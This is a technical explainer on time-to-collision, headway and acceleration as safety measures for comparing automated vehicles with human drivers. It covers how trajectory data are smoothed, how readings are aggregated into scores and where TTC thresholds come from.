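# Time-to-collision and acceleration as safety measures for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers

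## What time-to-collision and acceleration measure

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. Traffic engineers introduced it in 1972 to grade near misses between human drivers. Developers and testers of automated vehicles, which steer, speed up and brake by themselves for all or part of a trip, now use it too. They also look at acceleration, meaning how hard a vehicle brakes, speeds up or turns. Typically, a researcher calculates both quantities from recordings of people driving and compares them with those of the ego vehicle (the vehicle under evaluation). Sometimes the researcher evaluates only a driving model, a program that outputs a vehicle's motion, either to drive the vehicle or to simulate a human driver. If the results are similar to those of human drivers, or better, the researcher may present them as evidence of safety.

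### Why researchers use substitutes for crash counts

The direct way to compare an automated vehicle with a human driver is to count crashes per mile, but people crash rarely. In 2013, the US had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death at that rate, the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred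 cars, because about 96 deaths would have to occur first.

Ten years later, the smaller of those distances is within reach. The human death rate has hardly changed. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, put it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. The robotaxi company Waymo, which publishes its crash rates, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But most of the systems researchers want to rank have driven far fewer miles. A new software release has very few, and a driving model that exists only in simulation has none. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 0.02 such crashes in 100,000 miles, so a release that completes its first 100,000 miles without one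 has provided almost no evidence that it is safer than they are.

Road engineers faced the same problem long before automated vehicles. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) points out that a local road may take years to accumulate enough crashes for a reliable judgement. Engineers therefore turned to surrogate safety measures, which are computed from ordinary driving and stand in for crash risk. TTC and counts of hard-braking events are examples.

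Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* using an old model, the safety pyramid. The base consists of vehicles that pass without affecting each other. Above them are interactions, then potential collisions, then near-crashes (events in which only a sudden evasive action prevented a crash), and finally crashes. Every crash develops from a situation that was safe a few seconds earlier, so the frequent events in the lower layers should provide information about the rare crashes at the top.

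*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) observes that surrogate safety scores depend mainly on their own assumptions, not on calibration against real collisions. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) collected 33 measures published between 1967 and 2022, ran most of them on the same data, and checked how often pairs of measures agreed about which situations were riskier. The average agreement index was 0.65, where 1 means complete agreement. The measures are therefore not interchangeable, though this result does not show which one is right.

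### Time-to-collision and time headway

For one vehicle following another in the same lane, the formula is a single division:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

The closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's, and the gap runs from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. If an ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its leader is 40 m ahead at 25 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the TTC is 40 ÷ 5 = 8 seconds. If the leader is at least as fast as the ego vehicle, the gap is not shrinking, and the TTC is infinite by convention.

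Time-to-collision depends on how the gap between the vehicles is measured. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated traffic scenarios, defines the gap as the difference between the two vehicles' positions. Applying such a formula to positions at the vehicles' centres overstates the gap by about a car length. In the example, an extra 4.5 m adds 0.9 seconds to the time-to-collision.

A more general definition of TTC does not require the road users to share a lane. Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety measures, defines it as the earliest time at which the distance between two road users would fall to zero if each followed its predicted path, or as infinity if that would never happen. Versions that allow for sideways as well as forward motion are called two-dimensional TTC, and they differ in the details.

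TTC assumes that both road users keep their present speed and heading. If they do, they will collide at the computed moment, but real drivers seldom hold both constant. If the leader in the example starts braking at 3 m/s² and the ego vehicle does not respond, the collision comes after 3.8 seconds, less than half the TTC of 8. If the leader instead speeds up enough, there is no collision at all. Singh and colleagues compared plain TTC with a variant that holds each vehicle's acceleration constant instead of its speed, and the agreement index between the two was only 0.67. A TTC of 8 seconds therefore describes how fast the gap is closing now, relative to its size, and is a poor forecast of when a collision will happen.

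Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, here 40 ÷ 30 = 1.3 seconds. It is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now, so it requires no prediction about the leader. Singh and colleagues call this quantity gap time and use "time headway" for the same calculation with the distance measured from front bumper to front bumper, which with a 4.5 m leader would give 1.5 seconds. Anyone comparing headways from two studies should check which definition each one used.

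Time-to-collision (TTC) and headway can give opposite assessments of the same situation. If two cars are 10 m apart and both travelling at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and a safety score based on TTC alone would show no risk. The headway, however, is only a third of a second. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does not react, they collide in 1.8 seconds. Tailgating at matched speed is common on motorways, and TTC does not detect it until the gap starts to close.

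### Longitudinal and lateral acceleration

Longitudinal acceleration is the rate of change of speed along the direction of travel, and it is negative when the vehicle brakes. A car that slows from 30 to 25 m/s in two seconds has a longitudinal acceleration of −2.5 m/s². Engineers often express acceleration as a fraction of g, the acceleration of a falling object (9.8 m/s²).

Turning and changing lanes produce lateral acceleration, which acts at right angles to the direction of travel. On a steady curve it equals the speed squared divided by the radius of the curve. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a curve with a radius of 200 m, that is 400 ÷ 200 = 2 m/s², or about 0.2 g. It also equals the speed times the yaw rate, which is how fast the vehicle's heading turns, in radians per second (a full circle is about 6.28 radians). In the same example, the car covers 20 m of the curve each second, so its yaw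 rate is 20 ÷ 200 = 0.1 radians per second, and 20 × 0.1 is again 2 m/s². The yaw-rate formula is easier to use for a lane change, where the path bends one way and then the other and has no single radius. Both formulas assume that the vehicle is not sliding sideways.

Lateral acceleration in a curve rises with the square of speed, so even a modest increase in speed matters. At 28 m/s the same curve gives 3.92 m/s², which is the lateral limit in a definition of evasive action that Singh and colleagues adopt from earlier work. Under that definition, any manoeuvre above 4.95 m/s² longitudinally or 3.92 m/s² laterally is evasive, so a driver who takes this bend faster than 28 m/s counts as taking evasive action even when no other car is in sight.

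TTC is defined between two road users, while acceleration describes one vehicle's motion and doesn't show whether anyone else is nearby. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for a plastic bag on an empty road has a large acceleration but no TTC. When a distracted driver approaches a stopped queue at constant speed, the TTC falls towards zero while the acceleration stays at zero until the last second. In most dangerous encounters, the TTC falls and then somebody responds, which appears as acceleration. One of the oldest surrogate measures, time to accident (1967), combines the two by taking the TTC at the moment evasive action begins.

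Hard braking is therefore ambiguous. The same acceleration figure can come from a driver who noticed a hazard too late or from one who reacted well when another car cut in.

### Recordings of human drivers

Researchers need recordings of human driving to compare an automated vehicle's TTCs and braking with those of people. Naturalistic driving data are recordings of real traffic made by drones, roadside cameras or instrumented vehicles. Software converts the raw sensor output into trajectories, which give each vehicle's position at each moment, and computes the safety measures from them. Errors in position therefore cause errors in speed, which in turn cause errors in TTC and acceleration.

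*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known drone recordings, made above German motorways near Cologne. At six sites, a hovering drone filmed about 420 m of road at 25 frames a second, for 16.5 hours in total, and recorded 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes. From above, no vehicle hides another, and drivers do not know they are being filmed. Each pixel covers about 10 cm of road, and the detected centre of a vehicle is on average within 3 cm of where a human annotator would put it.

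The position measurements are very accurate, but not accurate enough to compute acceleration directly. If one frame misplaces a car by 3 cm, the speed between that frame and the next is off by 0.75 m/s, and an acceleration calculated from three successive frames can be off by 37 m/s², nearly 4 g. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fit a smooth motion to the whole track. Every user of the data needs such smoothing, though it may also understate the peak deceleration in short, sharp braking. The drone flew only in daytime, in sunny and windless weather. It filmed each vehicle for a median of 13.6 seconds and recorded no collisions. The critical moments in the data, which the team defined as low TTC or low time headway, came mainly from tailgating and risky lane changes.

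Roadside video is older. For the NGSIM dataset, the US Department of Transportation filmed traffic in 2005 and 2006 with rows of cameras on tall buildings, including 45 minutes at each of two Californian highways. Researchers have used the dataset heavily since, and its errors are well known. Krajewski and colleagues, who were presenting a rival dataset, found that its bounding boxes rarely match the vehicles' outlines. The raw tracks contain impossible speeds and accelerations, especially where vehicles pass from one camera's view to the next. They also sometimes place cars driving side by side in the same lane, which creates false collisions with a TTC of zero. A later team smoothed part of the data, but many errors remain after filtering. Newer systems do better but still make errors. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at signalised intersections, cites work from this year in which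 automatically derived TTC was still less reliable than TTC from ground-truth trajectories.

Instrumented cars record individual drivers instead of a section of road. In the American SHRP2 study, about 3,150 volunteers drove their own vehicles between 2010 and 2012 with a forward radar, cameras and a logger for the vehicle's internal data. An instrumented car senses mainly what lies ahead of it, and ordinary production sensors are less accurate than a drone's view. The volunteers also knew they were being recorded, which may have changed how they drove. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, prefer drone and camera data for that reason. Unlike highD, SHRP2 includes crashes, and Jiao and colleagues reconstructed 2,591 crashes and near-crashes from it.

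Logs from test fleets are the remaining kind of data. A test vehicle carries cameras, radar and laser scanners that cover all directions, and it records its own motion precisely. Its measurements of other vehicles get worse with distance and stop at the sensors' maximum range. Other drivers can often recognise the car by the equipment on its roof and may behave differently around it, so the human driving in these logs may partly be a reaction to the test vehicle.

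An error in the measured closing speed changes the TTC more when the closing speed is low. With a 40 m gap and a closing speed of 5 m/s, an error of 0.5 m/s in either direction gives a TTC between 7.3 and 8.9 seconds. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, the same error gives a TTC between 27 and 80 seconds.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the researcher gives the driving model a recorded situation and compares its output with what the human driver did. The output does not affect the next situation, which also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the recording is the starting point of a simulation, and the model's own actions determine the situations it then faces.

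Suppose a model always brakes half a second later than the human driver did. In an open-loop test, each comparison starts from the human's position and gap, so the starting TTC results from the human's driving, and the delay appears only as a small difference in acceleration. In a closed-loop test at a closing speed of 5 m/s, the delay shortens the gap by 2.5 m, and the model continues from the shorter TTC that results.

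A weakness of closed-loop tests is that the surrounding traffic has to react to the ego vehicle, and in simulation that traffic usually consists of driving models too. Siebinga and colleagues point out that many studies use traffic models that nobody has checked against natural driving. They recommend testing a model of human behaviour on recordings before relying on it in simulation.

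## How a recorded drive becomes a single score

After software turns a traffic recording into trajectories, a researcher computes speeds and accelerations, then the gap and TTC between the ego vehicle and another road user at every moment, and finally reduces thousands of values to one safety score. Each step involves choices, so two researchers who start from the same recording can disagree about which of two drives was safer.

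### From positions to speed, acceleration and TTC

A common way to get speed and acceleration is to take central differences, which use the frames on either side of the current one. If x is a vehicle's position along the road and Δt is the time between frames, then:

speed = (next x − previous x) ÷ 2Δt

acceleration = (next x − 2 × current x + previous x) ÷ Δt²

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second. In three successive frames, the ego vehicle's front bumper is at 100, 102 and 104 m, and the leader's is at 125, 126.5 and 128 m. The ego vehicle moves 4 m in 0.2 seconds, so its speed in the middle frame is 20 m/s. The leader moves 3 m in the same time, so its speed is 15 m/s. Both accelerations are zero. If the leader is 4.5 m long, the gap in the middle frame is 126.5 − 102 − 4.5 = 20 m and the TTC is 20 ÷ (20 − 15) = 4 seconds.

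If the tracking software places the ego vehicle 10 cm too far forward in the middle frame only, the computed acceleration becomes +10 m/s² in the frame before, −20 m/s² in the middle frame and +10 m/s² in the frame after, although the car never changed speed. The TTC is off by less than half a second. The error affects acceleration much more because the formula for acceleration divides by the square of the very short time between frames. A higher frame rate makes this worse, which is why an error of only 3 cm matters so much in highD, recorded at 25 frames a second.

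### Noise and smoothing

Punzo (2014), in *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns*, measured how common impossible values are in the raw NGSIM data from one period on Interstate 80. About 7% of the accelerations were below −5 m/s² and 13% were above 3 m/s², in dense traffic where few drivers had room to brake or accelerate that hard. About 7% of the minimum spacings between vehicles were negative, which would mean that the cars overlapped. Punzo found that only five of 19 journal studies since 2012 that used NGSIM trajectories had filtered the data at all.

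Smoothing alone is not enough for data this bad, because a filter that averages neighbouring frames spreads a jump of several metres over those frames instead of removing it. Montanino and Punzo (2013), in *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, therefore deleted the impossible points and rebuilt the missing stretch of trajectory before filtering out the remaining noise. The rebuilt stretch had to fit the distance the car covered, what a car can physically do, and the position of the vehicle ahead.

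Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that even this kind of repair could not fix the data. In *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (2022), they went back to the video and shifted each frame by the vehicle's reported position, so that a correct track would appear as a flat line. For one truck, the reported track deviated from the true one by between −1.2 m and +7.3 m within 80 m of road. An error that builds up gradually can leave the speeds looking reasonable, so filters and plausibility checks miss it, but the measured gap is still wrong. At a true gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, a 5 m error changes the TTC from 5 seconds to 3.75 or 6.25.

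These errors matter much less for studying traffic flow. When Punzo averaged speeds over cells of 10 m by 10 seconds, the raw and repaired data were almost indistinguishable. Safety measures depend on individual moments, so the errors are not averaged out.

The highD recordings start from far more accurate positions. Krajewski and colleagues then applied a Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother, which runs through each track forwards and backwards and estimates every position from all the detections, assuming that acceleration changes little from frame to frame. They report no check of the resulting speeds or accelerations against an instrumented car. Berghaus, Lamberty and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle trajectory dataset from drone videos including off-ramp and congested traffic*, did check their own drone recordings of another German motorway. They drove a van through the scene with a smartphone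 recording its motion, and compared the drone data with a sensor loop in the road. They put the typical deviation at 0.45 m/s for speed and 0.3 m/s² for acceleration.

A closing speed is calculated from two measured speeds, so it contains the errors of both. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) assumes that these errors are independent. If they are, a deviation of 0.45 m/s in each speed becomes 0.45 × √2 = 0.64 m/s in the closing speed. The TTC can then be less certain than in Section 1's example, where the error was 0.5 m/s.

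How much to smooth is a matter of judgement, and researchers differ enormously:

| Study | Data | Smoothing of speed |
|---|---|---|
| *SevDiff* (2026) | Drone video of a Chinese expressway | 7 frames, about 0.3 seconds |
| *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) | Satellite positioning in a Tesla | 1 second |
| *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) | Recordings from an automated test fleet | 11 seconds |

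The Tesla researchers used a moving average. The other two studies used a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a short curve to the points around each moment and takes the smoothed value from that curve. The window length has a large effect on measured braking. If a driver brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, a one-second moving average of the speed halves the peak to 4 m/s². If a driver brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds, the 11-second window reduces the peak to about 2.4 m/s², which looks like an ordinary stop at a traffic light. Too little smoothing, on the other hand, leaves many false instances of emergency braking in the recording.

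Smaller technical choices also matter. In *SevDiff*, nearly half of the data seemed to fail a test of whether the stored accelerations matched the speeds. The test used forward differences, which compare the current frame with the next one, while the stored values came from central differences. Switching the test to central differences cut the typical mismatch from 0.997 to 0.134 m/s², so two textbook formulas can disagree by about 1 m/s² on the same clean data. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, adds that the order of smoothing and differentiating affects the result.

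Some researchers also delete implausible values. *HERMES* removed short or broken tracks, then any vehicle reading above 20 m/s or 9 m/s². The full cleaning procedure kept 9.6% of the raw observations at one site and 15.2% at the other. If tracks break mostly when vehicles block the sensors' view of one another, such cleaning removes the most crowded moments, where conflicts are most likely.

Berghaus and colleagues point out that there is no standard measure of quality for processed trajectories. *Advanced computer vision for extracting georeferenced vehicle trajectories from drone imagery* (2024) takes a sensible approach, tuning its speed filter against the logs of an instrumented automated vehicle in the same scene and publishing the raw positions. With those positions, other researchers can repeat a comparison using a different filter and see whether the ranking changes.

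Computing TTC while driving is harder than computing it from a recording, because the vehicle cannot use frames it has not yet recorded. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) warns that smoothing with future samples introduces a delay, which the vehicle's safety margins have to cover. A TTC from a smoothed recording is therefore less noisy than the one the vehicle could have acted on at the time.

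### Which vehicle counts, and for how long

Once the trajectories are ready, the researcher has to decide which other road users to use when calculating the ego vehicle's TTC. The highD files list TTC for the vehicles ahead and behind, in the ego vehicle's own lane and in the adjacent lanes. Many scores use only the vehicle ahead in the same lane. An automated vehicle that often brakes for no reason can score very well on this measure because it rarely gets close to the vehicle ahead, even though the drivers behind it have to brake hard to avoid hitting it.

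For the NGSIM data, *HIA-GAT* (Malazizi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2026) computes TTC only for two vehicles in the same lane, with a positive gap and a closing speed above 0.5 feet per second (0.15 m/s). It labels a whole frame risky if any pair's TTC is below the threshold. A frame with more vehicles is therefore more likely to count as risky, even if everyone drives equally carefully. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, a frame with 100 pairs would have about a 9.5% chance of being labeled risky.

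With a threshold of half a second, roughly 5–14% of the frames in the data were risky. In 45 minutes of recording per site, this would mean that at least one vehicle was within half a second of a collision for a total of two to six minutes. That is hard to believe of ordinary motorway traffic, and position errors probably account for many of the risky frames.

The researcher must also decide when an encounter begins and ends. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, studied right-turning vehicles and cyclists going straight at junctions. They counted an encounter only if the vehicle and the cyclist were both moving and the later one had crossed the stop line before the earlier one left the area where their paths met. In a queue, they used only the closest pair. This definition gave 417 encounters in 24 hours at one Spanish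 junction. A looser definition would have added many harmless encounters and raised the average TTC.

On a motorway, encounters are less distinct. A driver who follows a truck for ten minutes may drift towards it and away again twenty times. A researcher could count that as one encounter with one minimum TTC (the lowest TTC reached during an encounter) or as twenty encounters, most of them mild. In highD, vehicles are also in the camera's view so briefly that the lowest TTC of a slow approach may occur after the car has left the picture.

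### One number from many readings

Suppose a researcher records the TTC in two drives once a second for ten seconds. In drive A, all ten readings are 5.0 seconds. In drive B, nine readings are 5.4 seconds and one is 1.4 seconds. The average is 5.0 seconds in both, but the driver in B came much closer to a collision.

The minimum TTC shows the difference, at 5.0 seconds for A and 1.4 for B. This minimum is now the standard summary of an encounter. Johnsson and Laureshyn call the reasons for this "purely pragmatic", because picking the lowest number in a list is easy. They would prefer the TTC at the moment when evasive action begins, which Section 1 called time to accident. They argue that once a driver starts to brake or swerve, any prediction of where the vehicle would otherwise have gone becomes unreliable, and the minimum usually comes after that point. The start of evasive action is difficult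 to find, however. They compared each track with the tracks of road users who had met nobody, and took evasive action to begin when the track no longer resembled any of them. The method agreed well with human observers in simple encounters, but failed when a road user was already reacting to somebody else.

A drive's minimum also depends on a single reading, so one tracking error can determine it. It tends to fall as the drive gets longer, because every extra minute is another chance for a low value. Comparing the minimum of a 10-minute automated drive with that of a 10-hour human drive would therefore favour the automated vehicle. The usual remedy is to take the minimum of each encounter and compare the averages or distributions of these minima.

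Some researchers replace the minimum with a low percentile, the value below which a given share of the readings fall. This protects against stray errors, but it can also leave out the dangerous readings. Only one reading in ten is low in drive B, so its 15th percentile is 5.4 seconds. Drive A's is 5.0, which makes B look safer than A on this measure.

Inverse TTC is the closing speed divided by the gap, or one divided by the TTC. A TTC of 5 seconds corresponds to 0.2 per second, and a TTC of 1.4 seconds to 0.714 per second, so short TTCs count for more in an average. The mean inverse TTC is 0.200 per second for drive A and 0.238 for drive B. B therefore scores as riskier, but the difference is small given that its TTC fell to 1.4 seconds.

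Two other measures count the time that a drive spends below a chosen TTC threshold, written τ. Minderhoud and Bovy introduced both in 2001. Time-exposed TTC (TET) adds up the time during which the TTC is at or below τ:

TET = Σ Δt, over all moments when TTC ≤ τ

Time-integrated TTC (TIT) also takes account of how far below the threshold the TTC is:

TIT = Σ (τ − TTC) × Δt, over the same moments

With a threshold of 3 seconds and one reading per second, drive A has a TET and a TIT of zero. Drive B has a TET of 1 second and a TIT of (3 − 1.4) × 1 = 1.6 seconds squared. If B's low reading had been 2.9 seconds, its TET would still be 1 second, but its TIT would be only 0.1 seconds squared. TIT can also be the same for situations that are not equally dangerous, since sixteen seconds at a TTC of 2.9 seconds give the same 1.6 as one second at 1.4.

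| Summary | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TTC | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Minimum TTC | 5.0 s | 1.4 s |
| 15th percentile | 5.0 s | 5.4 s |
| Mean inverse TTC | 0.200 per s | 0.238 per s |
| TET, threshold 3 s | 0 s | 1 s |
| TIT, threshold 3 s | 0 s² | 1.6 s² |

Both TET and TIT grow with the length of the recording. Criticality Metrics notes that dividing TET by the duration removes this dependence, but the result then depends on which duration the researcher uses. Drive B spent one of its ten seconds below the threshold, or 10%. If the driver had then continued for 90 seconds on an empty road, the share would have been 1%. Dividing by the time spent behind another vehicle instead excludes the empty road.

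Averages over time have a similar problem. At ten frames a second, a slow approach lasting 20 seconds contributes 200 readings, while a sudden cut-in lasting 2 seconds contributes 20. If a researcher averages all the readings together, the slow approach counts ten times as much as the cut-in.

### When there is no TTC

Most of the time, a car is not closing on anything and its TTC is infinite. A single infinite value makes the average infinite, so the researcher has to deal with these values before averaging. Suppose drive A continues for another ten seconds with a constant gap to the vehicle ahead. Nothing dangerous has happened, and the drive has arguably become safer on average.

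Suppose a drive has ten finite time-to-collision (TTC) readings that average 5 seconds and ten infinite ones. If the researcher drops the infinite readings, the mean TTC is 5.0 seconds. Capping TTC at 10 seconds gives a mean of (10 × 5 + 10 × 10) ÷ 20 = 7.5 seconds, and a cap of 20 seconds gives 12.5. Some software stores a missing TTC as a special value such as −1. If nobody removes these values before averaging, the mean falls to (50 − 10) ÷ 20 = 2.0 seconds and the minimum becomes −1. A driver who keeps a safe distance for longer then gets a worse average.

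The same drive can thus have a mean TTC of 2.0, 5.0, 7.5 or 12.5 seconds. Anyone who compares the mean TTCs of two groups of drivers needs to know which rule the researchers applied. This applies, for example, to *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which compares driving models with German, Chinese and American recordings.

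Dropping the infinite readings discards information about how often a driver closes in on others. If one driver approaches the car ahead once an hour and another does so every minute, with a TTC of 5 seconds each time, both have a mean TTC of 5 seconds. A researcher who drops infinite values should therefore also report what share of the drive those values made up.

Inverse TTC avoids most of this, because a constant gap has a closing speed of zero and so an inverse TTC of zero. The mean inverse for the extended drive A is 0.100 per second, half its value before the extension, and no cap or code is needed. Measurement noise also affects the inverse more predictably. With a gap of 40 m, an error of 0.5 m/s in the closing speed always changes the inverse TTC by 0.0125 per second, whereas the change in TTC itself can be anything from a fraction of a second to infinity. The inverse is negative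 when the gap is growing. If the researcher leaves the negative values in, time spent falling back from one car offsets time spent closing in on another, so it is safer to set them to zero.

Excluding very low closing speeds, as Malazizi and colleagues did, is another way to remove absurd values. It mostly affects slow queues, where vehicles are close together and barely moving relative to each other.

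### Averaging accelerations

Acceleration always has a value, but positive and negative values cancel when averaged. If a driver accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second and brakes at 2 m/s² for the next, the average is zero. The average longitudinal acceleration over any drive is the final speed minus the initial speed, divided by the duration, so every drive that starts and ends at a standstill has an average of exactly zero, however hard the driver braked in between. Similarly, the lateral acceleration of a left-hand bend cancels that of an equal right-hand bend.

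Positive and negative accelerations cancel in a plain average, so researchers remove the sign. The mean absolute value averages the sizes of the readings. The root mean square is the square root of the average of their squares, which gives large values more weight. For example, one drive might have ten readings of 1 m/s² in either direction, and another nine readings of 0.5 m/s² and one of −5.5 m/s². The mean absolute value is 1.0 m/s² for both, but the root mean square is 1.0 m/s² for the first and 1.8 m/s² for the second. The hard braking is clearest in the peak absolute values, which are 1.0 and 5.5 m/s².

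When the sign of the acceleration is removed, random measurement errors no longer cancel, so they raise the score. Suppose a human driver and an automated vehicle both have a true root mean square acceleration of 0.4 m/s². The automated vehicle's own sensors measure its motion almost perfectly, but a drone records the human with a random error of 0.3 m/s². The human's result will be √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 m/s², and the automated vehicle will appear 20% smoother only because of the drone's measurement error. For a fair comparison, researchers should measure both with the same sensors, or at least apply the same filter and estimate the remaining noise in each.

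Peak values are even more sensitive to measurement errors. *SevDiff* reports 376 isolated jumps in speed among more than 800,000 readings, with implied accelerations of up to 53.1 m/s². These were only 0.046% of the data, but without smoothing, one of them would have been the maximum. A high percentile, such as the 99th, is more reliable when there are many readings. Researchers can also count the events above a limit, such as braking harder than 3 m/s², if they divide the count by distance or time.

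### Runs that drop out of the average

A score can also mislead because of the drives it leaves out. Yang, Li and colleagues (*VLM-CASE*, 2026) tested four automated driving controllers in a simulator. The paper's own controller uses a model that judges the road surface and visibility from camera images, and tightens its safety limits accordingly. In the hardest test, the car ahead braked sharply to a stop on a dry, wet or snowy road. Each controller drove 18 runs on each surface.

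Yang and colleagues recorded the minimum TTC of each run and averaged these minima, but only over runs in which the vehicle stayed in its lane. They had a good reason for this, since a car that has slid off the road no longer faces the leader and its TTC means nothing. The consequence is visible in the results for VLM-MPC, a rival controller that lets a similar model choose the speed and following distance:

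| Surface | Successful runs | Average minimum TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 100% | 3.48 s |
| Wet | 78% | 4.18 s |
| Snow | 50% | 3.42 s |

VLM-MPC left the lane in nine of its 18 runs on snow, and its average TTC of 3.42 seconds covers only the other nine. Judged by TTC alone, it was about as safe on snow as on a dry road, and safer on a wet road than on either. Counting each lane departure as a TTC of zero would lower the snow average to 1.71 seconds. That penalty would be arbitrary, but so is implicitly giving the failures no weight. Yang and colleagues print the success rate beside the TTC, so their readers can see the problem, but a comparison that copied only the TTC column would hide it.

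Yang and colleagues point out a second example in the same study. On snow with no car ahead, the adaptive controller completed all 18 runs, while two controllers that did not adapt to the surface completed 6 of 18. Mean distance from the lane centre nevertheless made the adaptive controller look worse, at 0.20 m against about 0.05 m for the others. A run ended when the car left its lane, so most of the failing controllers' readings came from the easy stretch before the departure. The smallest distance to the lane edge ranked the controllers correctly, averaging 0.18 m for the adaptive controller and −0.07 and −0.14 m for the others, where a negative value means that the car had crossed the line.

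The speeds in that test also need careful interpretation. Among successful runs on snow, the non-adaptive controllers averaged 48.7 km/h and the adaptive one 44.0 km/h, which Yang and colleagues describe as a modest reduction. However, the non-adaptive controllers succeeded only at the lowest target speed on each of the two maps, 40 and 70 km/h, while the adaptive controller's average covers all six targets, up to 90 km/h. On a dry road, all three controllers averaged 58.8 km/h across the six targets. The adaptive controller therefore probably gave up more than 4.7 km/h to stay on the road in snow.

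Recordings of real test drives can miss the worst moments in a similar way. If a safety driver takes over just before the TTC reaches its lowest point, the minimum in the log results from human braking. If the researcher ends the recording at the takeover, the minimum is missing.

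## The case for safety thresholds

A safety threshold is a fixed limit on a measure such as TTC or acceleration. A vehicle that crosses it has driven unsafely, however well it drove the rest of the time. Thresholds avoid several of the problems with averages. Drives A and B in Section 2 had the same mean TTC of 5.0 seconds, but with a limit of 1.5 seconds, drive A passes and drive B fails because its TTC once fell to 1.4 seconds. An infinite TTC passes, so nobody has to choose a cap, and an hour on an empty road cannot make up for one narrow escape. A tester can also apply a limit to a single run of new software, without recordings of human drivers.

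### A time-based scale of danger

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed grading near misses by the time left until two vehicles would collide, so that researchers could detect them objectively. Time is a natural unit because avoiding a collision takes time. A gap of 10 m leaves 10 seconds at a closing speed of 1 m/s, but only two-thirds of a second at 15 m/s.

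According to Johnsson and Laureshyn, Hayward also argued for using the lowest TTC of an encounter, because that is when the road users are closest to colliding. In 1977 Hydén suggested using the TTC when one of them starts to brake or swerve, which is the time to accident described in Section 1. (Singh and colleagues date the idea to 1967.) The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique, a method for grading conflicts between road users, was based on the time to accident and the road user's speed when the braking or swerving starts.

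The two choices can give different ratings for the same encounter. Suppose two drivers each close on a slower vehicle at 10 m/s. The first starts braking gently, at 1.8 m/s², when the TTC is 3 seconds, and the TTC keeps falling to a minimum of about 1.6 seconds. The second is distracted, notices the vehicle at a TTC of 1.6 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², which makes the TTC rise at once. Both encounters have a minimum TTC of about 1.6 seconds, but the times to accident are 3.0 and 1.6 seconds. If each driver had reacted a second later, the first would have needed to brake at 2.5 m/s² to avoid a collision and the second at 8.3 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

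Johnsson and Laureshyn prefer Hydén's value partly because of a distinction Güttinger drew in 1982. A conflict can be a situation that may still end in a collision, depending on whether the evasive action works, or it can be an outcome, in which case anyone who knows the minimum TTC already knows that no collision happened. They argue that the first kind is a better basis for predicting crashes because it comes before them in the same chain of events. They also cite a 1991 experiment in which Kruysse stopped videos of conflicts at different stages. The opening phase gave viewers enough information to predict their final severity ratings, and the later stages added very little.

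Automated benchmarks use the minimum anyway, for the practical reason given in Section 2.

### Where the limits come from

The common limit of 1.5 seconds is based on reaction time. A driver needs roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard, decide what to do and press the brake. If the TTC is shorter than that, a driver who has not yet noticed the hazard will usually hit it.

Braking takes time as well. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the shortest TTC from which a driver can still avoid a collision is:

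TTC needed = reaction time + closing speed ÷ (2 × braking)

With a reaction time of one second, this gives:

| Closing speed | TTC needed, braking at 8 m/s² | TTC needed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.3 s | 1.8 s |
| 10 m/s | 1.6 s | 2.7 s |
| 20 m/s | 2.3 s | 4.3 s |

A time-to-collision limit of 1.5 seconds suits a driver who brakes as hard as possible at a closing speed of up to 8 m/s (29 km/h), which is typical of town traffic. The limit has to be higher at higher closing speeds, or if the driver should be able to stop without emergency braking. This explains much of the spread in the limits used in traffic conflict studies, which range from about 1.5 to 4 seconds.

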